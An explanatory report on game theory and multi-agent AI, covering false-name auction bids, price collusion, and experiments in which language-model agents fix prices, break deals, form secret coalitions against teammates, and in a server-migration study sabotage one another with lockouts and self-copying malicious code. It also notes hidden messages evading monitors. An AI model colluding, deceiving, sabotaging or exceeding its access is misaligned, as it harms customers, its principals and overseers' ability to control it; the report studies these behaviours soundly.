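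Most of these models are now old, but researchers still have to allow for order effects. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures what agents value when they book for a customer, first checks whether a model's choices depend on the order of the options. If they do, the test cannot show which option the model prefers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards options listed first.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* measures in dollars how much sellers can influence shopping agents. The study found that agents respond to some marketing cues and not others, in a pattern that only partly resembles that of human shoppers. If an agent is as likely to choose a $33 kettle with a "bestseller" badge as the same kettle at $30 without one, the badge is worth $3 to the seller. More generally, if a badge adds *a* to an option's appeal and each extra dollar subtracts *b*, the badge offsets a price increase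 of *a/b* dollars. An agent can therefore appear easy to influence either because the badge sways it strongly or because it gives little weight to price.

### One party, many names

A seller that gains from answering first can improve its chances by running several agents under different names. Computer scientists call the use of false identities a Sybil attack, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to verify identities, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that are unrealistic in a large network.

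The obvious checks don't stop one attacker from posing as many members. A network could ask each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, but the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member. An attacker with a thousand times that member's computing power can then pass as a thousand members. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and create as many names as it likes. If the network instead lets three existing members vouch for a new one, an attacker with three names can vouch for any number of others.

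False identities also defeat the strategy that worked best against the lying scout, which was to ignore any scout that two others had contradicted. A party that controlled two of the four scouts could have both tell the same lie and get an honest scout ignored.

### How false names can win an auction

Bidding under false names can be profitable even in auctions that economists designed to reward honesty. Suppose a town is auctioning two neighbouring market stalls, and two bidders each want both stalls or neither. One values the pair at 100 and the other values it at 80.

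The town uses a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. Bidders state what each stall or combination is worth to them, and the stalls go wherever the total of the winning bids is highest. Each winner then pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

**payment = the others' best total without this winner − the others' total with this winner**

If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins and the rival gets nothing. The rival would have received a pair worth 80 if the first bidder had not taken part, so the first bidder pays that loss of 80. Its bid decides whether it wins but not how much it pays, so it has no reason to lie about what the stalls are worth.

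Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) use these values in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* to show what changes when the rival registers under two names and bids for one stall under each.

| Rival's bids | Who gets the stalls | Rival pays | Rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for the pair, under one name | First bidder | 0 | 0 |
| 101 for the pair, under one name | Rival | 100 | −20 |
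| 80 for each stall, under two names | Rival | 20 + 20 = 40 | 40 |
| 101 for each stall, under two names | Rival | 0 + 0 = 0 | 80 |

In the last row, one false name wins the left-hand stall. Without it, the best total for everyone else would be 101, because the other false name's bid for the right-hand stall beats the first bidder's 100 for the pair. With it, everyone else still gets 101, so it pays 101 − 101 = 0. The same calculation applies to the other false name. The town earns nothing instead of 80, and the stalls go to the bidder who values them less.

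The trick is risky if the rival doesn't know who else is bidding. If a third bidder had offered 90 for the left-hand stall alone, the rival would have had to pay 90 for a pair worth 80 to it.

Changing the auction's rules cannot fully solve the problem. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) proves that when bidders can bid on combinations of goods, no auction can both rule out any gain from false names and always give the goods to those who value them most. VCG is still safe in some cases, such as when the items are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. According to *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, if there is a limit to how much more goods are worth together than apart, false names can reduce VCG's efficiency only by a bounded factor.

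Votes are even harder to protect. Conitzer and Yokoo describe the best rule for choosing between two options that gives nobody a reason to vote twice. If everyone votes for the same option, the group takes it, and otherwise it tosses a coin. A group split 100 to 1 would have only a 50% chance of getting what the 100 want.

### Why cheap agent accounts make this worse

In 2002, Yokoo and colleagues were already worried that a second email address cost almost nothing. But a person using twenty names still had to write twenty sets of messages and keep them consistent. With AI agents, one owner can run twenty copies, each with its own history and conversations. Anthropic notes that an owner can copy or repurpose an agent at will, and that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose".

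Disposable names also let a bidder win an item with the help of a bid it never pays. In another example from Conitzer and Yokoo, one bidder offers 100 for a pair of items and a second offers 40 for the first item alone. A third bidder values the second item at 20 and would win nothing by bidding honestly. It bids 100 for the first item under one name and 60 for the second under another. Both bids win, and the bidder owes 40 under the first name and nothing under the second. It then abandons the first name and keeps the second item for free.

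Websites have long limited mass registration with puzzles that are easy for people and hard for programs. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that these puzzles never stopped a person from opening a few extra accounts by hand, and that one extra account can be enough to cheat in an auction. A market for AI agents can't rely on such puzzles anyway, because its honest customers are programs too. It could check who owns each agent, but Conitzer and Yokoo warn that many people refuse to reveal their real identity online.

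## When does collusion pay, and do language-model agents collude?

In a cartel, competing sellers act like a single seller by agreeing on a high price and sharing the profit. But each member is tempted to charge slightly less than agreed and take the others' customers.

### Why a cartel can hold together

Suppose n stalls at a market sell identical umbrellas. Each umbrella costs a stall $5, and customers will pay up to $15. Customers always buy from the cheapest stall, and stalls tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

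If the stalls compete only once, the price falls to about $5. At any higher price, a stall could gain by charging a cent less than the others and taking every customer. As in the polling game, the Nash equilibrium leaves every player worse off than if all of them had held back.

The result can change in a repeated game, where the same players meet many times and can reward or punish each other later. Suppose every stall charges $15 until somebody charges less, and then charges $5 forever. Economists call this a *grim trigger* strategy. Let Π be the stalls' total daily profit at $15, and let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit tomorrow. If the stalls discount the future only because the market has a 10% chance of closing for good each day, δ is 0.9.

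A stall that keeps to the high price earns Π/n every day. The total value of this is

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / (n(1 − δ))

A stall that undercuts the others by a cent earns almost all of Π today and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is therefore at least as good when Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

**δ ≥ 1 − 1/n**

To sustain collusion, two stalls need a discount factor δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and eight need 0.875. A larger cartel needs more patience because each member has a smaller share of the profit to lose and more customers to gain by undercutting the others.

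The threat of a price war is credible, because once everyone charges $5, no stall can gain by raising its price alone. But the threat only works if there are later days on which to carry it out. If everyone knows which day is the last, no stall has a reason to avoid undercutting the others on that day. Since that price war will happen whatever the stalls do the day before, they have no reason to avoid undercutting then either, and the same argument applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

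Software agents can easily be patient enough to sustain collusion. Suppose a company values profit a year from now at 95% of profit today, and its agent reviews prices every hour. Then δ from one review to the next is about 0.999994, which is high enough under the formula to sustain a cartel of roughly 170,000 sellers. A cartel of fast agents is more likely to fail for reasons other than impatience.

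### What weakens a cartel

The formula assumes that everyone notices a price cut immediately, but a seller can offer discounts in secret. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model this by letting the rival notice a cut only with probability ρ. If the rival doesn't notice, the seller keeps the extra profit and the cartel continues. For two umbrella stalls, the condition for sustaining collusion becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). The stalls need a δ of at least 0.5 if they notice every cut, 0.67 if they notice half of them, and 0.91 if they notice one in ten. Agents that negotiate each sale in private messages can't watch each other as closely as agents that post public prices.

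High profits also attract new sellers. If δ is 0.8, five stalls can barely sustain a cartel, and a sixth makes it unstable by raising the minimum δ to 0.83. The newcomer may not want to join, since it can take every customer by charging $14.99. The members then have to let it in and accept smaller shares, or compete with it and give up the high price.

Unequal sellers also find it harder to cooperate. By the same calculation as before, a stall with a share s of the cartel's sales needs a δ of at least 1 − s. Three equal stalls each need 0.67, but a stall with only 10% of the sales needs 0.9. The others could offer it a bigger share, at their own expense. Sellers with different costs may also disagree about which price to fix. Every member has to meet the condition, so one impatient seller can end the cartel.

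In many real markets, only some customers switch to a cheaper seller. Keppo and colleagues prove that in their model of such a market, sellers need more patience to sustain a higher cartel price. So less patient sellers who could not sustain the most profitable price might still sustain a modest increase.

### When only a coalition can gain

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by acting alone, but a group may still gain by acting together. In the auction of two market stalls, one bidder again values the pair at 100, but its rivals are now two separate people who each want one stall and value it at 40. If everyone bids honestly, the first bidder wins both stalls and pays 80.

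Neither rival can profit by lying if the other bids honestly. To win a stall, it would have to bid more than 60, and it would then pay 100 − 40 = 60 for something worth 40. But if both bid 101, each wins a stall and pays 101 − 101 = 0, so each gains 40 and the town earns nothing.

Unlike a price cartel, this deal works in a single auction. Once one rival has bid 101, the other gets its stall for free whether it bids 101 or an honest 40, so it gains nothing by breaking its promise. One exchange of messages beforehand may be enough to arrange it. Checking whether any single bidder could profit by lying would not reveal the problem.

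### From simple learning programs to language models

Theory shows that patient sellers can sustain high prices, but it also allows low ones. For the umbrella stalls, $15 forever is an equilibrium, and so are $5 forever and many prices in between. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory does not predict which of these outcomes real agents will reach. Researchers therefore let pricing programs compete and observe the prices that result.

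Calvano and co-authors (2020) tested pricing programs that use Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each. Copies of the program learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they could not communicate. When the researchers forced one copy to cut its price, the other responded with a price war, after which prices gradually recovered. According to Bichler and colleagues, later studies found that such results depend on details such as how the programs explore and whether they are identical.

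Bichler and colleagues also ran a tougher test with seven standard learning algorithms, in which two sellers offered identical goods and the seller with the lower price took every customer. They tried all 28 pairings, including each algorithm against itself. After ten million rounds, prices were close to cost in 25 of the pairings.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the learning programs with language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes such an experiment. In each round, the agents set prices, saw every firm's price and their own sales and profit, and could write themselves notes for the next round. One version of the prompt warned against anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged exploration and mentioned that a firm can sell more by pricing below a competitor. Keppo and colleagues report that the wording affected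 how high prices went, but that prices stayed above the competitive level with both versions.

### Giving the agents a private channel

Models have improved greatly since 2024, and many agents can now talk to each other. To test how much this matters, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In some games, the agents also had a private channel. One of these agents warned the others in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margin, and offered to divide the market into niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

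Even after the channel was removed, the agents could see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not report how far above cost the prices were, so it is hard to tell how much customers would have lost.

Agents have also formed cartels in auctions. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions with an optional messaging channel. All the models tested used the channel to negotiate and enforce price floors, although the prompts did not suggest it.

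A market operator can ban private channels or read them. But researchers have shown that models can pass hidden messages in conversations that look innocent to someone monitoring them.

### Cartels between vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings. Each agent runs its own vending machine, finds suppliers, negotiates with them and sets prices, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk by the company's co-founder. The machines stand at the same location, so the agents compete for the same customers. They can undercut each other or make deals.

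In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted to itself that the coordination had worked, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). The price of bottled water rose to $3, Futurism reported.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May, still joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models, and that it made less money. When it declined to join, its reason was more often concern about the consequences than ethics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two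 models were equally prone to collude.

Anthropic attributes the improvement in Opus 4.8 to dropping the business-skills training it had given the previous model, Opus 4.7, after finding that this training contributed to dishonesty, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*. Andon Labs' co-founder, quoted by Backlist, said that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 explains the model's lower Vending-Bench score and that the model struggled against adversarial agents. Rewarding an agent for business success could plausibly teach it to fix prices as well as mislead suppliers. However, Anthropic's explanation is about dishonesty in general, and an agent can propose a cartel without being dishonest.

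The next contest, reported in July and August, involved Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The models ran their vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 per bottled drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026).

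The umbrella example involves almost exactly this temptation. If the three machines shared the customers equally at $2.15, each would earn 65 cents on a third of the bottles. At $2.14, a machine that attracted every customer would earn 64 cents on every bottle, nearly three times as much in total, until the others responded. Three equal sellers need a δ of only about 0.67 to resist undercutting, and Sol had months of sales ahead of it. It broke the deal anyway, which makes sense if it expected the others to retaliate slowly but is otherwise poor long-term planning.

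TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all its runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Three models are too few to show that breaking truces caused its success, and Opus 5 may have been better at buying and selling.

Agents sometimes pursued price-fixing even after recognising that it was wrong. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products. Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and illegal even in a simulation, then pursued it anyway, calling it market stabilisation (NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*). These agents were competing in a game with a clear score and no real customers, so they may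 behave differently in a real shop. But an owner who gives an agent a profit target creates a similar incentive.

### Do teammates collude against their own team?

Sellers in a market have a reason to collude because they can profit at their customers' expense. Agents on the same team are supposed to share a goal, but if some of them form a coalition anyway, they may harm the principal they all work for. Researchers study this risk partly because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in ways that nobody had authorised.

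In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents that had to schedule meetings, assign software tasks or transfer hospital patients. The agents discussed their plans before choosing their actions. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents on each team a secret channel but did not tell them to do anything harmful with it. They tested 19 models, with 20 runs each.

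To measure whether the pair had gained at the others' expense, the researchers calculated each agent's *regret*, the number of extra points it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. A separate AI model also rated the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

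| Result, compared with a team without a secret channel | Pair received no special instructions | Prompt told the pair to maximise its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, even without instructions. Results rose for 11 of the 19 models, which is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference, each model's result would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that the channel gave the pair extra room to communicate, so part of any advantage may have come from better planning rather than secrecy. In one example message from the paper, an agent claims a task that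 suits it and suggests that its partner take another.

The evidence is stronger for agents told to favour themselves, since 15 or more of 19 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Even these agents often planned collusion in their messages but then acted normally. A monitor that checks only messages would raise a false alarm in these cases, and it could miss pairs that favour themselves in their actions while sending harmless-looking messages.

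The damage a coalition could do depended on its members. In the hospital simulation, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually succeeded, whether they sought a quiet advantage or open sabotage. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer useful actions available and often failed. An owner with limited time for monitoring should probably start with the agents that control something everyone else needs.

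Coalitions could also gain by misleading their teammates. The most reliable tactic was to present a bad choice as helpful. Claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired because the coalition's members all went for the same attractive task and got in each other's way. In the worst cases, this more than doubled the coalition's own regret.

### Which conditions break collusion?

Most of these experiments used nearly identical agents. Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion survives when the agents differ, as they probably would if separate companies deployed them. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. In every round, each agent set the price of a product that cost $1 to supply. The agents had to learn from their results how demand responded to prices.

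With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47, and a single company controlling both would have charged $1.92. The researchers prompted patient agents to value the next round at 0.95 of the present one, and short-sighted agents to care only about the present round. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

| Pair of agents | Price reached | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
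| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agents of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% |

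Differences in patience and information reduced the price increase by more than half, as the theory of hidden cuts and impatient sellers predicts. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program had a similar or larger effect, and these pairs never settled on a stable price. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the simpler program could not interpret the language model's signals of cooperation. A difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

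The researchers also tested larger groups of patient agents, but they compared every group's prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers join, so their figures understate the markups in these groups. They report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, which would mean that a fifth seller almost ended collusion. If these runs used the paper's default demand settings, its formulas give the following benchmarks instead of $1.47.

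| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

On this calculation, adding sellers weakens collusion but doesn't end it. Five sellers never reached a stable price. The lowest of their five final prices was $1.51, so customers who bought from the others paid more. Impatience can't explain why the larger groups struggled, because five equal umbrella stalls need a δ of 0.8 to sustain collusion and these agents had 0.95. The larger groups more likely found it hard to settle on a common price without talking, since four sellers took about 540 rounds to do so, compared with about 195 for two.

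Prices also depend on how a company connects the model to its market. When Bichler and colleagues tested agents against copies of themselves, agents that read the full list of past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high, even though the sellers offered identical goods and the cheapest took every customer. Prices fell towards the competitive level when agents read only a summary of past results and updated their pricing plan once every 25 rounds. A company might choose the second design just because it needs fewer calls to the model and therefore costs less.

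Bichler and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on diversity alone. When they paired two language-model agents with different designs, one sometimes set a high price and the other learned to charge a little less. The first would then briefly cut its price to win back sales before raising it again. Both sellers' prices kept changing but could stay well above cost. Most of Keppo and colleagues' mixed pairs also charged more than the competitive price.

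Explicit instructions to avoid collusion can also help. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI, it responded to such instructions. The behaviour of Opus 5 and Fable 5 in the vending simulations suggests that an agent's own knowledge of the rules is a weaker safeguard, at least when its instructions emphasise profit.

Evidence from real markets is scarce because companies have only recently begun to let language models set prices. Assad and co-authors (2024), cited by Keppo and colleagues, studied older pricing software at German petrol stations and found that profit margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted such software. This fits the finding that collusion is easier between similar agents.

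### Is matching a price collusion?

Competition law in many countries bans agreements to fix prices, which economists call explicit collusion, but generally allows a seller to independently match a rival's price. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without any agreement by watching and responding to each other, and customers may pay the same as they would under explicit collusion.

AI agents make this distinction harder to apply. In one case reported by NeuronFeed, Fable 5 told a rival that it could not agree to fix prices, while privately planning to match its competitors. A court that saw only the messages would find a refusal. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* says that explicit and tacit collusion may be hard to tell apart when agents communicate in ways that people do not understand.

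Researchers disagree about when to use the word "collusion." Keppo and colleagues say that high prices harm consumers regardless of the reasoning behind them. They call the outcome collusion if prices are stable and above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues measure much the same thing but avoid the word because of its legal meaning. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion more broadly, as autonomous agents cooperating in any way that people do not want.

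Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion. Two umbrella stalls might both charge $5 because competition has pushed the price as low as it can go. A high price is stronger evidence, but it can also arise without cooperation. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, two copies of a simple algorithm called UCB kept prices at 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. UCB learns only from its own profit and doesn't use the rival's price, so it can't make threats or keep promises. The copies probably tried the same prices at the same time. If so, each learned that high prices are profitable, but neither learned what would happen if it charged less than the other.

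A better test is to force one seller to cut its price for a round and watch how the others respond, as Calvano and co-authors did. A competing seller will lower its price only as far as this increases its own profit, while one enforcing a cartel may go lower and accept a temporary loss to punish the cut. If the others punish the cut and then return to the high price together, their conduct meets the definition of collusion, even if they never exchanged a message. Whether it breaks the rules depends on the market.

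### Do the agents reason strategically?

An agent might keep prices high because it has worked out that a price cut would provoke retaliation, or because it read many times in training that price wars are ruinous and repeats the lesson whether or not it applies. Keppo and colleagues note that language models were trained on texts that include textbooks on competition. Their agents often mentioned avoiding a price war, but the researchers caution that this written reasoning does not show how the model reached its decision.

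The agents' prices depended on their goals. When the prompt told both agents to ignore the future, they settled at the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues found that some agents could also influence a rival. When these agents faced a simple program that always undercut the last price it saw, they quickly learned to post high prices, which the program followed upwards. An agent that only copied its rival, or only maximized its next-round profit, would have followed the program down towards cost.

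Other behaviour is easier to explain as a habit. In one run by Keppo and colleagues, a short-sighted agent faced a patient rival that charged about $1.65. The paper's demand formula implies that the short-sighted agent would have earned the most per round by charging about $1.55, but it charged $1.60. The mistake cost it only about 1% of its profit, so the agent may not have detected it, but it shows that prices can stay above the level that best serves an agent's own goal.

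Bichler and colleagues also found that a short search rule with no reasoning about the rival could imitate the agents that updated every 25 rounds. The rule mostly keeps its previous prices, giving more weight to those that recently earned a good profit. It tries a few slightly higher prices but avoids going far above its current range. This was enough to explain how the agents competed with copies of themselves and how they profited by undercutting slower learning programs. The same kind of model can therefore look strategic in one design and behave much like a simple rule in another. Bichler and colleagues conclude that competition authorities need to examine how a company has deployed a pricing agent, as well as its model and prompt.

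## What happens when agents with clashing orders share a system?

Agents can also come into conflict because their principals gave them incompatible orders and, unlike sellers in a price war, none of them knows that it has rivals. Suppose three housemates each hire a decorator to paint their shared kitchen a different colour, and nobody mentions the other two decorators. Each decorator comes back from lunch to find the morning's work painted over in another colour, and has to decide whether this is a mix-up or vandalism.

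### The migration experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a software version of this problem. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, to rewrite a Python server program that ran on a fourth machine, which all three could change. One agent had to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript, and the researchers did not tell them about each other. Each model had 120 four-hour runs. The Korean news report *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격* (송, 2026) lists six models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

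All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing their work. The agents shut down each other's programs, set the shutdowns to repeat automatically, and disabled each other's accounts. They also planted malicious code, some of which copied itself or appeared to belong to another agent. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Ending | Meaning | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
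| Force | One agent locked the others out | Common with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part | Some runs |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | 98% of runs with Mythos 5 |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going after four hours | Dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

One reader's summary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, ranks Sonnet 5 second to Mythos 5 in truces. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours, which was still ample time for damage to occur.

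More capable models were not always more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked the others out before trying anything more constructive. In some runs the winner later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce, so the 98% includes runs in which one agent had already won by force.

Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had not.

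### How a truce can fail the principals

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and have the losers give up their claim to it. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent proposed this contest because it expected Rust to win. In its reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to seem to be "metric shopping", or picking the measure that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded gracefully.

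Two of the three users therefore did not get what they had asked for, as *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out. Some users had to lose, because the program could not move to three languages at once. But the agents also decided which user would win, and by what standard. A company might choose Go because its staff already know it, which a speed test would not measure.

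The share of truces thus measures how often the agents agreed, not how well they served their users. A truce is much better for users when the agents stop and ask for a human, because the users can then settle the question themselves. The 98% figure includes truces with and without such a request.

### A game of chicken

The polling game becomes a different game if a clash between the two agents does enough damage. Suppose two agents share a server, and each can either hold back and ask the owners what they want, or fight for control. The payoffs are the same as in the polling game, except that if both agents fight, they ruin the server and each gets 0 instead of 2.

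| | B holds back | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fights** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A does better by fighting if B holds back (4 rather than 3), and by holding back if B fights (1 rather than 0). There are two Nash equilibria in which one agent fights and the other holds back, and each agent prefers the one in which it fights.

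In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random. If B fights with probability p, A gets an average of 4(1 − p) from fighting and 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p from holding back. These are equal when p is one half. The agents then fight each other a quarter of the time, and each gets 2 on average.

The outcomes of the migration runs roughly match the cells of the table. In passive runs, all but one agent gave way, and in unsettled runs, the agents kept fighting. A truce in which the agents stop and ask for help corresponds to the top-left cell, which is not an equilibrium in a single round because either agent could gain by fighting. Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached some kind of truce, so the one-round game predicts their behaviour poorly unless something else sustained the truces.

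The performance contest could do this. It works like a traffic light, which shows one driver green and the other red, and neither gains by disobeying. An agent that loses the contest gets 1 by giving way and 0 by fighting on, so it gives way. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. If each agent is equally likely to win, each gets (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, which is better than fighting at random but worse than the 3 each gets by asking the owners.

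A rigged contest is just as stable, because the loser still gets 1 by accepting the result and 0 by rejecting it. Suppose the Rust agent can pick a measure that gives it a 90% chance of winning. Its average payoff is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, and its rival's is 1.3. The Rust agent would rather hold the contest than ask the owners, which would give it only 3.

A driver can also win at chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it. A program that automatically keeps shutting down a rival's work is a similar commitment, since it keeps running without any further decision by the agent. The agents disguised some of these programs, which made them harder to remove but meant they couldn't deter a rival that didn't know about them.

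### When defence looks like attack

Chicken explains why agents might fight over something only one can have, but not why they took each other for saboteurs. Political scientists use the term *security dilemma* for situations where one side's efforts to protect itself look like preparations for an attack. A country that enlarges its army out of fear gives its neighbour a reason to do the same, even if neither wants a war.

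In the migration experiment, an agent that restored its own version of the program also wiped out someone else's. Whether this looked like an attack depended on what other explanations the victim considered. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that another user of the server is hostile, and that a hostile user would delete its work 90% of the time. If it thinks a well-meaning user would do so only 5% of the time, then after finding its work gone it should put the chance of hostility at

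0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

But a well-meaning user with a conflicting order might delete the work just as often as a hostile one. If the agent raises its estimate for the well-meaning user from 5% to 90%, the chance of hostility stays at 20%, because the deletion no longer favours either explanation. An agent that never considers conflicting orders can therefore reason correctly from the evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

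Anthropic similarly suspects that coordination depends partly on whether a model considers what others are thinking and how they will react. It blames the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to consider others' goals. The misunderstanding also tends to confirm itself, because once an agent retaliates, the other side really is under attack.

A security dilemma is usually worse when attacking is easier than defending and when the two are hard to tell apart. Both conditions held here. Shutting down a rival's program protected an agent's work and destroyed the rival's, so it was both defence and attack. The agents also had administrator rights, so whichever moved first could lock the others out. A Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out and noted that it was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that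 would make the server unusable.

### Where the games fit badly

Unlike players in a textbook game of chicken, the agents in the migration experiment didn't know at the start who else was involved, what the others could do or what goals they had. They also had four hours to undo their moves, write to each other or change the rules, whereas players in chicken each make one choice. An agent that locks out its rivals removes them from the game, and the payoff table has no cell for that outcome. The payoffs are also invented, since nobody knows how a Claude model weighs finishing a task against avoiding damage.

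The security dilemma doesn't fully fit either, because in its pure form both sides would be content if they could trust each other. Here, even after clearing up the misunderstanding, the agents would still have had orders to rewrite one program in three different languages. Researchers could separate the two causes by repeating the experiment with agents that know each other's orders from the start. If the sabotage stopped, misunderstanding was probably the main cause, and if it continued, the conflicting orders were enough to cause it.

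### When copies make the same mistake

The agents in each run were copies of one model, and they tended to misread the situation in the same way. A *correlated failure* happens when many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, instructions or information.

Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making some serious mistake, so that three make it on average. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that 18 or more make it is less than one in ten billion. If the agents always act alike, there is a 10% chance that all 30 make it. Testing one agent gives the same 10% in both cases, so the owner can't tell from it which kind of group they have.

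Adding more agents does little to spread the risk. If the mistakes of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the share of n agents that fail varies as much as it would among

**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

independent agents. With ρ = 0.2, 30 agents spread the risk only as well as about 4.4 independent ones, and a thousand agents only as well as about 5. Correlated mistakes also weaken schemes in which several agents vote on an answer.

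Anthropic found that agents running on the same model made very similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

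These coincidences did little harm, but sharing a code repository caused more trouble. When 80 agents worked on a game for 12 hours, those running Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 sets of changes and those running Opus 4.6 submitted 980. These agents merged few of their changes into the main program and often abandoned those that conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by avoiding files that other agents were working on. Only agents running Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while sharing files.

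Similar choices are more dangerous when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,500. About 22 programs polling at that rate could send 2.4 million requests in an hour.

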